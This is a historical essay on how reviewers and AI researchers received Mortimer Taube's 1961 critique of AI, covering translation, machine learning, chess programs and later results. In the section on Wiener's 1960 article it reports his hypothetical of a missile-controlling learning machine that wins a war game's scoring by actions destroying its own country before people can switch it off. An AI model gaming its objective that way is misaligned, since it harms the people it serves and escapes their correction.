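# The Reception of Mortimer Taube's Computers and Common Sense

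## Taube and the argument of his book

In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), a book of fewer than 140 pages, the American philosopher and librarian Mortimer Taube argued that research on "thinking machines" was not sound science. In his subtitle, he called such machines a myth. He was criticizing artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field had had that name for only about five years. Reviewers in library, science-policy and business journals considered the book's argument, and some praised it. AI researchers rejected it. Later historians tended to treat Taube as an extremist, or left him out and began their accounts of AI criticism with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who published his own attack in 1965.

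### A philosopher in the retrieval business

Taube (1910–1965) earned a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1935 and a certificate in librarianship a year later. After some years in university libraries, he moved to the Library of Congress in 1944 and ran its Science and Technology Project from 1947 to 1949. The project struggled with the volume of scientific reports, which had multiplied during the war. In 1947 a cataloguer took an average of two hours and twenty minutes to describe a single title, according to *Mortimer Taube and his legacy* (Vieira and Karpinski, 2024). Taube turned to machinery for help, and in 1949 he proposed a moving belt that would carry catalogue cards past a photoelectric cell. The cell would trip a shutter so that a camera could copy the lines a user wanted. After working at the Atomic Energy Commission, he founded Documentation Incorporated in 1952. Its clients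 eventually included NASA and the US Air Force.

Taube made his name with coordinate indexing, a way of retrieving documents by combining single index terms. A conventional catalogue files each book under a subject heading fixed in advance. Taube split subjects into single words, which he called "uniterms", and let the searcher combine them. Suppose an engineer wants reports on the corrosion of aluminium in seawater. One card lists the numbers of all the reports under "corrosion", a second does the same for "aluminium" and a third for "seawater". The numbers that appear on all three cards identify the reports to retrieve. Comparing the numbers requires no knowledge of metallurgy, so a punched-card machine can do it, but a person still has to read each report and choose the words for it.

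The method caught on. The biographical entry *Mortimer Taube* (1998) quotes Wilfred Lancaster, a leading writer on information retrieval, who credited Taube with "the real impetus to modern methods of information retrieval".

Taube knew computing and was not opposed to machines. Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, calls him an "information processing" insider. That is fair, but his expertise was in punched cards, index terms and government contracts. He did not work on programs that played games or proved theorems, and he came to the AI literature as a technically trained reader from a neighbouring field.

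### AI in 1961

The field had produced a modest number of programs and some very large forecasts. One of Taube's main targets was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote to solve many kinds of problem by one method. A user gave GPS a starting point, a goal and a list of permitted operations. The program looked for a difference between the starting point and the goal, tried an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and repeated the process on any difference that remained. Other programs played chess badly and checkers somewhat better. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM adjusted how it scored positions based on the games it played. Machine translation, the use of computers to translate one human language into another, drew the most public interest. In a book on the subject, Delavenay (1960) complained that newspapers had been announcing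 finished translating machines since 1954 and that every such report was premature. Much of the money for this work came from the US government, particularly the armed forces.

### Four premises

Taube's argument is not easy to follow. He admitted in his introduction that it sometimes became devious, but defended this by saying that "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound". G. Jahoda quotes the line in *Machine Translation* (1962), a review for college librarians that also gives a useful, blunt summary of the book. In simplified form, the argument is as follows.

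1. A machine can do only what someone has formalised. To formalise a task is to state it as explicit rules over symbols, so that a machine can carry it out without understanding.
2. Nobody has formalised translation, learning or meaning, and nobody is likely to.
3. The literature on thinking machines treats what could be true as if someone had established it.
4. The people who review work in the field share its assumptions, so criticism has to come from outside.

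Taube's argument is partly about machines and partly about the people who study them, and a reader can accept one part without the other. For example, a reader might think the AI literature is full of overstatement and still expect computers to translate Russian one day.

### Translation and meaning

Taube gave translation the longest chapter in the book, 21 pages. As Jahoda reports the reasoning, it starts from a machine that is to turn language A into language B. The machine has no understanding to fall back on, so the translation must be formal, which is to say that the rules must apply to the marks on the page by their shape alone. For such rules to exist, Taube thought, two things would have to hold:

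- each language breaks up into formal elements, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on for A, and *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ for B;
- the elements match one to one, so that every *a* has exactly one partner among the *b*s, and every *b* exactly one among the *a*s.

If both hold, the machine only has to look up each *a* and print its partner. Taube denied both and concluded that nobody would mechanise translation.

Taube was surely right that words do not match one to one. English "know" is sometimes *savoir* in French and sometimes *connaître*, and a machine cannot tell which from the form of the English word alone. But it is much less clear that mechanical translation needs a one-to-one match. A program could use a rule to choose *savoir* before some kinds of phrase and *connaître* before others, and that rule would be as formal as a dictionary entry. As it stands, the argument excludes only word-for-word substitution.

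Taube could answer that such rules are endless, because a word's meaning in a sentence depends on more than anyone could list. That answer relies entirely on his denial that languages have formal elements, and to support that denial he needed a theory of meaning.

Taube set out his account of meaning in his last chapter, "Meaning as a Continuum". Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, quotes its central passage, which discusses the sentence "this stone is grey". Taube held that the sentence's meaning shades off into a background of everything the stone is not, so it cannot be written down as a separate unit. People overlook this background when they care only whether the sentence is true. Taube did not object to logicians abstracting certain formal relations from experience and studying them. The "basic error of formalism", he wrote, was to mistake these abstractions for the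 whole of reality, when "experience is primarily aesthetic, an affair of feeling and not logic". If meaning is continuous in this way, one language contains no discrete pieces for a machine to pair with pieces of another.

This is a serious philosophical position, and it owes a good deal to Alfred North Whitehead, whose technical vocabulary Taube borrows. But it does not prove that machine translation is impossible. Sound is continuous too, and engineers record it digitally by measuring it often enough. To rule out machine translation, Taube would have had to show that no finite approximation to meaning is good enough for the purpose, and some purposes are undemanding. The logician Bar Hillel (1954) had already suggested that even a good translation of a scientific paper might not require the full capacities of a human brain. Bar Hillel asked how much of the work one could reduce to a small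 set of elementary operations. The answer could be about half, but Taube's argument does not allow for a partial answer.

If machines cannot deal with meaning, they also cannot write abstracts or choose index terms, which was an awkward consequence for Taube's own field. Jahoda drew this inference from the book. Taube had no reason to resist it, because his own system had always left the choice of terms to people.

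### Learning the rules and learning to play

Chess was the standard example of machine learning in 1961, and Taube distinguished learning its rules from learning to play it. The rules form a short list, including that bishops move diagonally and that a king may not move into check, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon. But a beginner who knows every rule still loses, and gets better through practice that nobody has reduced to a list. Taube granted that one could formalise the rules, though he estimated that this would take 10<sup>120</sup> instructions for a forty-move game. He held that learning to play is not a formal process, and so no one can mechanise it. He then extended this conclusion by analogy to learning in general.

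The distinction is sound, but Taube's argument from it relies on an ambiguous premise, that a machine can do only what someone has formalised. This may mean that every step a machine takes must follow an explicit rule. That is true of any digital computer, but it leaves open whether a rule-governed procedure for adjusting play could produce skill that nobody wrote down. The premise may instead mean that someone must first state the skill itself as rules. Samuel's checkers program was already evidence against this, because Samuel had specified how the scoring should change but not all the scores that resulted.

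Taube avoided this difficulty by denying that anything of this kind is learning. According to its publisher, the book was about whether machines could learn "in the same sense as humans learn", and Taube set that standard high. In a 1960 letter he had argued that playing chess includes seeing the board, for instance seeing at a glance that a line between two pieces is empty, and enjoying what one sees. He accepted that a computer could approximate the glance by calculation, but not that the calculation was the same thing. On this view, a program could choose excellent moves for forty turns and still not have played chess. This protects the claim from refutation but makes it much less interesting to anyone who wanted to know how good the moves would be.

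### What could be true

Taube's complaint about the literature is separate, and stronger. He devoted an early chapter to "Possibility as a Guide to Research Activity", and returned to the theme when discussing learning machines. In the later chapter, as quoted by Bardi, he warned that once reputable scientists accept explanations "merely on the basis that they could be true", science "becomes indistinguishable from superstition".

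Taube had in mind a slide in reasoning that goes roughly from "nobody has proved that a machine cannot think" to "it is possible that one can." Because a possibility is reasonable to investigate, laboratories take it up and agencies pay for the work. Before long, people describe the programs as early examples of machine thought, even though whether machines can think was the question under investigation.

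A doctrine that Taube named man-machine identity contributed to the slide. According to this doctrine, the brain is nothing but a machine, so another machine can simulate it. But even if the brain is a physical mechanism, it does not follow that anyone knows how it works, or that the computers of 1961 could imitate it by any method then known.

GPS, for example, did solve problems once a person had stated them as objects, operations and goals. Bardi reports Taube's objection that such rule-based methods worked in controlled settings but were far from the way people solve problems, which depends heavily on context. Stating a problem in the required form is also often the hard part, and the user of GPS did it. The word "general" in the program's name described an ambition. Any claim that Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves confused that ambition with the result would need support from quotations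 in their papers. But Taube did not invent the problem of premature announcements. Delavenay, who wanted research on translation to succeed, had made the same complaint about the press a year earlier.

The overstatement mattered to Taube because the public was paying. He gave 19 pages to man-machine relations in defence systems, nearly as many as he gave to translation.

### Alchemists and critics

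Taube thought scientists' usual checks on one another's work had failed. If an editor and a referee both assume man-machine identity, they can correct a paper's details but will never question its subject. He therefore proposed "science criticism", in which outside critics would judge scientific enterprises as critics judge literature and the arts. The physicist Alvin Weinberg took up this proposal in his review.

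An addendum, "On Scientific Aberrations", contains the comparison that readers remembered. In the passage that Bardi reproduces, Taube says that he has been evaluating aberrations of the scientific enterprise, not individual scientists. He does not accuse AI researchers of lying, and supposes that they believe they are doing science. Everyone admits, he goes on, that there were aberrations in the past, such as alchemy and phrenology (the reading of character from the shape of the skull), and that astrology and numerology are on the fringes today. But he doubts that the line between "cloth and fringe" is sharp, and to show this he lists telepathy, psychoanalysis, progressive education, opinion polling, hotel keeping and cosmetology. He concludes that neither public acceptance nor academic standing guarantees that an enterprise is sound.

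That moral is modest and true, but it supports Taube's case less than the comparison with alchemy might suggest. The history of phrenology shows that a respectable field can be worthless, but not that any particular respectable field is. To show that, Taube needs his arguments about translation and learning. The list is also so miscellaneous that a hostile reader could take it as evidence of his temper, since it includes opinion polling, which gets checked against an election every few years.

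Taube expected hostile readers. He wrote in the preface that science is an activity "carried out by men, not by demigods, nor even high priests", and that its critics should expect no better treatment than other critics. He said that people dismiss critics of the arts as sour and uncreative, and critics of religious doctrine as heretics, and that critics of science "may expect to be pilloried and what is worse, disregarded".

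## Reviews from librarians, scientists and economists

*Computers and Common Sense* attracted attention at first, although Taube had predicted that readers would disregard him. By the spring of 1963, journals of librarianship, documentation and business had all discussed it. The reviewers included Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran a nuclear laboratory; Robert Solo, an economist; and G. Jahoda, who worked for an oil company's research arm. None of the three built thinking machines. The AI researchers Laing and Reitman also reviewed the book and rejected it.

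### Weinberg's case for critics of science

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large government centre for nuclear research in Tennessee. He reviewed the book for *Library Quarterly* in 1962, and historians quote the passage on Taube's proposal for science criticism.

Weinberg observed that the arts have always taken their critics for granted, while scientists tend to assume that they need none, because bad science disagrees with nature and so can in principle be detected objectively. He then explained why Taube thought this safeguard had failed in research on thinking machines. The field studies things that people have made, and its questions are logical, so agreement with experiment does not separate good work from bad. Referees cannot separate them either if, as Taube held, they share the field's assumptions. Unsound work would do little harm if it were cheap, but computers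 are expensive, so someone should ask whether the whole enterprise is valid.

Weinberg was restating Taube here and did not vouch for every step. He also raised the main objection, which is that specialists do science, so anyone who criticises it broadly will know less than they do. This makes the job "excruciatingly difficult". He wrote with evident respect that this had not deterred Taube. According to Bardi, he also hoped that the critique would have influence beyond AI.

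Weinberg makes the argument more carefully than Taube did. In a passage that Bardi quotes, Taube held that there is bad science "in just the same sense as there is bad poetry". He complained that the word "science" had become an "accolade" that people give an enterprise to make it good. But if a chemist reports the wrong melting point, another chemist can measure it again, and nobody can check a sonnet that way. Weinberg allowed for this difference by arguing that science needs critics of the literary kind only where measurement cannot settle a question.

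Measurement is possible in AI more often than Taube supposed. A program is an artefact, but anyone can check how well it performs. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long survey for *Fortune* magazine, reports that Arthur Samuel's checkers program by then consistently beat Samuel. He also describes a test of ideas from GPS, the problem-solving program that Taube had attacked. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how an investment trust officer chose securities and wrote a program to make the same choices. In several tests the program predicted the officer's portfolios with "astonishing accuracy", down to the number of shares. This is a comparison with nature in Weinberg's sense, because the officer could have chosen differently, but it is a narrow one. Two quite different procedures can produce the same portfolio, so the match does not prove that the officer reasoned as the program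 did.

Experiments are much less help with words such as "creative". Newell, Shaw and Simon defined creativity as a kind of problem solving that shows novelty, unconventionality, persistence and the ability to formulate very difficult problems. Newell and Simon then argued that a sufficiently complex program might one day produce "effective surprise", and that people would then have to call it creative or change their definition. Burck reports that critics replied that the definition allowed too little for motives and emotions. No measurement will settle that dispute, because it is about which definition to adopt, and a critic with a doctorate in philosophy is at no disadvantage in it.

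### Solo on Taube's standing

Solo (1963), in *Automation*, a thirteen-page article for the *Journal of Business*, called Taube an outstanding theorist and inventor, and "one of the most successful business practitioners" of computer-based data processing. This description contradicts one easy objection to the book, that Taube was a philosopher and librarian who did not understand computers.

Taube's success in business shows that he was not a crank. It gives less support to his arguments, since a man can run a good retrieval company and be wrong about chess. His experience is most relevant to practical questions, such as what computers cost and how far they fall short of what customers are promised. He also had a commercial interest, because people chose the index terms in his system, and a machine that could choose them would have been a competitor. That does not make his reasoning wrong,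 but it makes his business background a reason for caution as well as trust.

### What librarians made of the book

Jahoda, of Esso Research and Engineering, reviewed the book in *College and Research Libraries* in September 1962. He found the writing interesting and often amusing, but its tone raised "some doubt as to the author's detachment", a quality he thought essential in a critic. This is a fair comment on Taube's manner, though the literary critics Taube took as his model are often partisan, and people still learn from them.

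Jahoda summarised the arguments about translation and chess without saying whether they were sound. He praised the effect he expected the book to have. About ten years earlier, Taube had introduced his uniterm system along with serious charges against traditional indexes. Librarians were still debating those charges in 1962, but Jahoda thought that Taube's words and deeds had stimulated work in the field and benefited the profession. He saw Taube's opponents this time as ahead of the times instead of behind them, and had no doubt that the new book would also stimulate thought and action.

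The precedent is weaker than it looks because librarians could test Uniterms against their existing method by indexing the same reports both ways and comparing the results. *Computers and Common Sense* mostly described what researchers could not do, so it gave them much less to test.

The book also reassured librarians, on what Jahoda called "a rather unsophisticated level", that computers would not take their jobs. Some engineers were then claiming that a computer could replace a library and that readers would telephone it for answers, much as they did for a recorded weather report. Not everyone in the profession was alarmed. In *Where Facts Are*, which appeared just before Jahoda's review in the same issue, Richard Ryan of the Library of Congress wrote that machines alone would not let scientists and librarians keep up with new publications, but he expected a combination of old and new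 techniques to do so. Still, librarians had a reason to like Taube's conclusion apart from the quality of his reasoning, so a friendly reception among them is weaker evidence that he was right.

The book also reached specialists in Taube's own field. Saul Cass and C. D. Gull reviewed it over two pages in *American Documentation* in 1962. The idea in Taube's subtitle seems to have circulated more widely, judging by the title of Science News' *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines*, published in October 1961. However, that title mentions neither Taube nor his book, and others held the same view.

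### A footnote in a library debate

Six months after Jahoda's review, the same journal published *The Specter of Automated Creativity* (Pings, 1963), which drew on Taube's book in criticizing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vern Pings, the librarian of Wayne State University's College of Medicine in Detroit, called cybernetics a metaphysical system and therefore a pseudoscience, although a useful one. He argued that such systems stimulate the imagination through analogy, but mislead when people forget that two things can share some attributes without being the same.

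Pings traced the error in steps. Someone assumes that only living things have a certain property. An engineer then finds the property in a machine and concludes that the machine is in some sense alive. Once that belief is common, people study the machine to learn about life. Samuel's program fits the pattern: if only minds learn, and the program learns, then the program has a mind and psychologists can learn about minds by studying it. The argument depends on its opening assumption, which nobody has tested.

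Pings cites Taube at the end of this argument, in a footnote that refers first to Arnold Ludwig's *The Mystery of Life* and then, for comparison, to *Computers and Common Sense*, with no page number. He uses Taube as a supporting authority, and the note does not show how much Taube influenced him, but their arguments closely resemble each other. Pings writes that researchers announce machines that think, learn or decide, although nobody knows how people do these things. He adds that they use such arguments to get research funds, and that anyone who claims to need a computer gains status at once.

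Pings's best example is an airline booking. A clerk presses a button and learns in seconds whether a flight has a free seat. For Pings, the important fact was that airlines could now keep track of their flights, which had outgrown telephones and handwritten charts. It mattered less to him whether someone described the computer as having consulted its memory and decided that the passenger could not travel.

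Pings was less successful with chess. He reported that a computer examining a million moves a second would need 10<sup>95</sup> years to consider the first move of a forty-move game. Since people do play chess, he concluded that they must understand it by some means other than formal logic, and that a completely logical computer cannot be creative. But the figure shows only that no person or machine plays by examining every possible line of play. Samuel faced the same obstacle on a smaller scale in checkers, which by Burck's account offers 10<sup>40</sup> choices per game, so he gave his program rules of thumb for deciding which moves to explore. The program followed formal rules throughout and never searched every possibility.

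Pings did not oppose computers, but he thought that putting information into one was worth the expense only when a great deal had accumulated on a narrow subject. He also insisted that information is not yet knowledge, since most of his readers could stare at a book of Chinese characters and learn nothing. He described Mediphone, a commercial service that claimed to hold the relevant information on 8,000 drugs. When a doctor called, another physician answered, interpreted the question and evaluated what was in the files.

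### May an outsider judge a whole field?

Taube came to AI from a neighbouring field and, as Garvey stresses, criticised it on behalf of the public good. Such outside criticism has some merit. Weinberg himself argued in an essay on science funding, a year after his review, that experts judging their own field are a weak safeguard and that people from adjoining fields should help to assess it.

The case for letting outsiders judge a field rests largely on incentives. A referee who works in a field benefits from its budget and prestige, and has little reason to ask whether the field should exist. Colleagues may not restrain one another in public either. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. Burck found that Simon still stood by this in 1964, with three years left, although no chess program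 then played much better than an advanced novice. Noticing that gap does not require knowing how to program. If agencies spend public money partly because of such forecasts, it is reasonable for someone with no stake in them to check whether they come true.

But people who knew the programs well also objected to the field on principle, so Taube was mistaken if he thought insiders could criticise it only in detail. Burck reports that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do, and even about what they had already done. Some participants in the debate believed that no machine would ever form concepts and generalise as people do. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared the field to pioneers at the edge of a continent who had tested their axes "on twigs". Ulric Neisser, who had written with Selfridge on pattern recognition,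 went further. He argued that human thought is part of a person's growth, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, and that existing and proposed programs had none of these features.

Burck described an article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who warned that people would hand over to computers decisions that need human judgement. He accepted that they had a point, but noted that they had based their warnings on supposition, not experience. Taube made the same complaint about AI research, and an outside critic who predicts what machines will never do is open to it as well.

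Taube's estimate that it would take 10<sup>120</sup> instructions to formalise a forty-move game of chess illustrates Weinberg's objection that the critic knows less than the specialists, because a chess programmer would have caught the mistake at once. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave that figure in 1950 as a rough count of the ways such a game can go. A machine that examined all of them would never finish, but a short program can state the rules. Perhaps Taube meant instructions carried out rather than written down. In that case the figure has no bearing on the work of formalising the rules, which is what Jahoda reports him as using it for.

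A mistake of this kind weakens some of Taube's criticisms much more than others. It is a reason to distrust his claims about what machines can and cannot do, which depend on technical detail. It hardly affects his complaint that researchers treated possibilities as established facts, because any careful reader can check that against what they wrote. The public's interest in the cost is a separate matter, and skill in programming does not give researchers the final say on it.

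How much an outsider needs to know also depends on what the outsider has the power to do. An art critic cannot close a gallery, and Taube, in his comparison with the arts, did not ask for any greater power over laboratories. A critic who only publishes needs to know less than an official who cancels a grant, because specialists can answer the critic before anyone acts.

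## AI researchers' replies and how they have held up

Taube was arguing with specialists before he published his book. In 1960 he joined a discussion in *Science* about what machines could do. The other participants were Arthur Samuel of IBM, R. A. MacGowan, and Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics.

### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His main evidence was checkers. The simplest kind of program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the best total, and opponents find its play rigid. A learning program periodically reviews earlier games, works out which weights would have matched the won games best, and plays on with those. Wiener reported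 that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

This alarmed him because machines are fast. Suppose a learning machine controls a country's missiles, and its designers have trained it on a war game. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may earn a winning score through actions that destroy the country. People might not understand its plan until it was too late to switch it off.

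In his letter, Taube denied that machines play games at all, because a player sees the board and enjoys the game. "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football," he wrote, and he accused computer enthusiasts of redefining the word "game". The comparison with football is poor, because the rules of football require players to move a ball with their bodies, while the rules of chess do not require sight. People play chess by post, and someone blind from birth can learn it. Taube's definition also does not address Wiener's worry, since a machine that starts a war does the same damage whether or not it enjoys the game.

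Taube would have had a stronger case against another claim in the same article, Wiener's statement that machines already played "a fair amateur game at chess". Two years later the best program was probably Alan Kotok's at MIT, and it did well against good players only occasionally, with a head start such as an extra queen. So a famous scientist had overstated what the machines could do, which is what Taube's book complained about.

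Samuel replied to Wiener that September, insisting that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. On this point Samuel, who wrote the best-known learning program, was closer to Taube than to Wiener. But he did not think the research was a mistake. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The first half contradicts Taube's subtitle and the second contradicts Wiener, whether or not Samuel had either of them in mind. He still disliked Wiener's 1960 article two decades later, when Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed by contrast.

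### Armer's answer

The best-known reply from Taube's opponents is Paul Armer's "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines". Armer ran the computer sciences department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, and later helped hire Dreyfus. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted his paper in *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early and widely read anthology of AI research. Armer sorted people into negativists, who deny that machines can show intelligence, and positivists (unrelated to the philosophical school), who believe they can. He admitted he had once been a negativist himself.

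Armer dealt with Taube's book in his first footnote, where he wrote that the book condemned AI research and referred readers to reviews by Richard Laing and Walter Reitman, "particularly the former". The footnote does not give the reviewers' arguments, so it cannot show how well either man answered Taube. Reitman was a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell and Simon worked. That does not discredit his review, but it fits Taube's complaint that the field's judges were also its members.

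In his own argument, Armer treats intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions. A machine may be far ahead of a person at arithmetic, a little behind at checkers and unable to recognise faces. If the machine scores higher on some abilities and lower on others, nobody can say which is more intelligent overall without first deciding how much each ability counts. On this view, "Is it intelligent?" is a badly formed question, and people should ask how much of each ability the machine has.

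Armer objected to what he called the "argument of invidious comparison," in which a critic picks something that people do well and machines do badly, then judges machines in general by it. He cited Taube's remark about chess pieces of unusual design as an example. A person can work out which piece in an oddly carved set is the bishop and play a normal game, but the chess programs of the time took no visual input from a board.

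Armer was right that this has no bearing on how well a program chooses its moves. But the remark has some value because it draws attention to work that people did for the machine. Before a chess program could start, someone had to turn the wooden pieces into symbols, much as the user of GPS had to prepare each problem. Describing such a program as playing chess unaided left out this step. Engineers had not mechanised it in 1961, but phone applications can now read a position from a photograph.

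The continuum also limits what Armer's own side can claim. Positivists may not declare a machine intelligent for winning at checkers, just as critics may not condemn one for failing to recognise a bishop. The continuum rests on the premise that people and machines differ only in degree, which Taube denied. He thought that a machine working on the shapes of symbols had no grasp of their meaning. A scale on which every device scores something cannot express that view, so Armer needed a separate argument against it.

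Armer, a defender of the field, conceded that exaggerated claims had provoked some of the hostility to it. This is close to Taube's complaint about the literature, but Armer offered it to explain the critics' attitude, and it does not imply that he thought the research unsound.

### Counting chess games

Shannon worked out the figure of 10<sup>120</sup>, which Taube took for a count of instructions, in his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The arithmetic is short. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can go about 30 × 30 = 900 ways, or roughly 10<sup>3</sup>. A game of forty moves contains forty such pairs:

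(10<sup>3</sup>)<sup>40</sup> = 10<sup>120</sup>.

A machine that examined a million of these continuations every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years. (Pings's figure of 10<sup>95</sup> years was much too low, though his argument does not depend on it.)

The figure counts the lines of play in an exhaustive search. A program can play chess with a few thousand instructions, just as the instructions for long multiplication fit on one page but work for an unlimited number of sums. A program can also choose which lines to examine. In 1957 Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote one that considered only the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). This left 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401 final positions to judge, compared with 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 in a full search to the same depth. The program took about eight minutes per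 move.

Bernstein's program played weakly, because a program that discards 23 moves out of 30 will sometimes discard the good one. Taube's distinction between knowing the rules and knowing how to play has some force here, since no master could state in full how he decides which moves deserve a look. But programmers also found a way to skip lines at no risk, called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found a safe move for White, it can reject a second move as soon as it finds one reply by Black that makes that move worse than the first, without looking at Black's other replies. If the program tries the best moves first, it evaluates only 900 + 900 − 1 = 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions and reaches the same decision as if it had evaluated them all.

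### Chess since 1961

Wiener, who was not a chess expert, passed on the opinion of friends working on the problem that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, or between 1970 and 1985. Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine, earned the title of master in the United States in 1983. Simon was far too optimistic in expecting a computer to be world champion by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, or about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> in three minutes, which is a tiny fraction of 10<sup>120</sup>.

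Shannon had chosen chess partly because people generally supposed that it required thinking. He expected a good chess program to force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Taube had narrowed the meaning of "play" in advance, but he claimed to be using the word in its usual sense. Usage has gone against him, since few people who lost to a machine doubted that they had been playing against something. Such losses were common by the time van Gelder (1997) wrote *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, a few months after Kasparov's defeat. He remarked that people lost to arcade games, bridge programs and pocket chess machines so often that they no longer noticed.

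Deep Blue's victory gives much less support to the doctrine of man-machine identity, because the machine examined 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for their experiments. Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing, observes that Kronrod's meaning is not entirely clear. If he meant that chess would teach researchers about intelligence in general, some of them were disappointed. They complained that tournaments rewarded fast searching, and that programmers had given up methods, such as dividing a position into parts, that could have taught the field more.

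AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, bears more directly on what Taube wrote about learning. It started with the rules of chess and no human games or advice, and trained by playing against itself. For each position it estimated the result as a number *v*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When the game ended with the actual result *z*, the training procedure adjusted the program's internal weights to make (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> smaller and to make the program favour the moves its search had ranked highest. After several hours of training it could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

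AlphaZero's training uses the method Wiener described in 1960, but on a far larger scale. Samuel had to list the features of a position that his program would weigh, whereas AlphaZero's designers did not. Taube held that learning to play is not a formal process and that nobody could mechanise it. AlphaZero's training is entirely formal, and it produced a skill that nobody had written down. This result also counts against Samuel's slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, unless "what has gone in" includes everything that follows from the training procedure.

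### Translation since 1961

For a time, events seemed to favour Taube on translation. In 1966, a year after his death, the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on government-funded research in machine translation. The committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Machine translations still needed human editors, and editing could cost as much as translating from scratch. In one experiment, readers rated machine translations of Russian scientific prose as less intelligible and less faithful to the original than human ones. The committee recommended research in linguistics and aids for human translators. American funding for machine translation fell sharply.

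The report supports Taube's view that the public was paying for something it had not received, but not his reasons. The committee compared costs and tested samples, and did not argue that the nature of meaning made machine translation impossible. Its members included David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation, so here too people within the field criticised more than its details.

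Useful machine translation arrived in a small way in 1977, when Canada began using a system named METEO to translate English weather forecasts into French. METEO could handle forecasts because they use few words and few kinds of sentence, but it could not have translated a novel. Taube's argument did not allow for this kind of partial success.

Broader success came after researchers stopped trying to write all the rules themselves. Around 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM trained a system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

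P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English. The second is the probability of finding *f* in French where the English has *e*. The system estimated both by counting in existing text. "Know" had some probability of corresponding to *savoir* and some of corresponding to *connaître*, and a word could also match several words at once or none. So machine translation turned out not to need the one-to-one match that Taube thought necessary.

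Neural networks, which learn by adjusting very large numbers of weights, replaced such systems in the 2010s. In 2016 Google said that its translation service handled more than 100 billion words a day. In 1960 Bar-Hillel, by then much more pessimistic, had given the example of a child who finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." He thought that no program then imaginable could tell that this pen is a playpen and not a writing tool, because the program would need to know how large boxes and both kinds of pen are. He was right about the programs of his day, but current systems can interpret the sentence correctly.

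### A proof by machine

Armer also quoted a demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem, though he did not attribute it to Taube. The demand is an extreme case of invidious comparison, because mathematicians had failed to prove the theorem for three centuries, and a test that nobody had passed could not distinguish people from machines. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines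 of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

Taube would have accepted that a machine could check the proof, because checking means applying explicit rules to symbols, which is the work he thought machines were fit for. But nobody had a set of rules that led to the proof. The claim that a machine can do only what someone has formalised is therefore false if it means that a person must first have stated how to do the particular task.

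The proof also meets the standard of evidence that Taube set for the field. He objected to scientists who accepted explanations because they could be true, but anyone with enough computing power can run the checker on this proof.

### Claims that need other tests

These results have made Taube's claims about performance out of date, but they do not show that the researchers of 1961 had good evidence for their own. A forecast may come true even if the forecaster had little reason to make it, so each statement has to be judged against the programs that existed at the time. The claims for Samuel's checkers program hold up by that standard, but Wiener's sentence about amateur chess does not, despite Deep Blue's later success.

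Meaning is harder to test, because people disagree about what would count as understanding. A good translation shows that a machine can produce the right words, but Taube could reply, as he did about chess, that this is not the same as understanding them. His picture of meaning as a continuum looks better now than it did in 1961. Neural translation systems represent each word as a list of hundreds of numbers that change with the surrounding sentence, and words with similar meanings have similar numbers. This is closer to a continuum than to a dictionary with separate entries. Taube may have been right that meaning does not divide into neat pieces, but he may have been wrong to think this would stop a machine.

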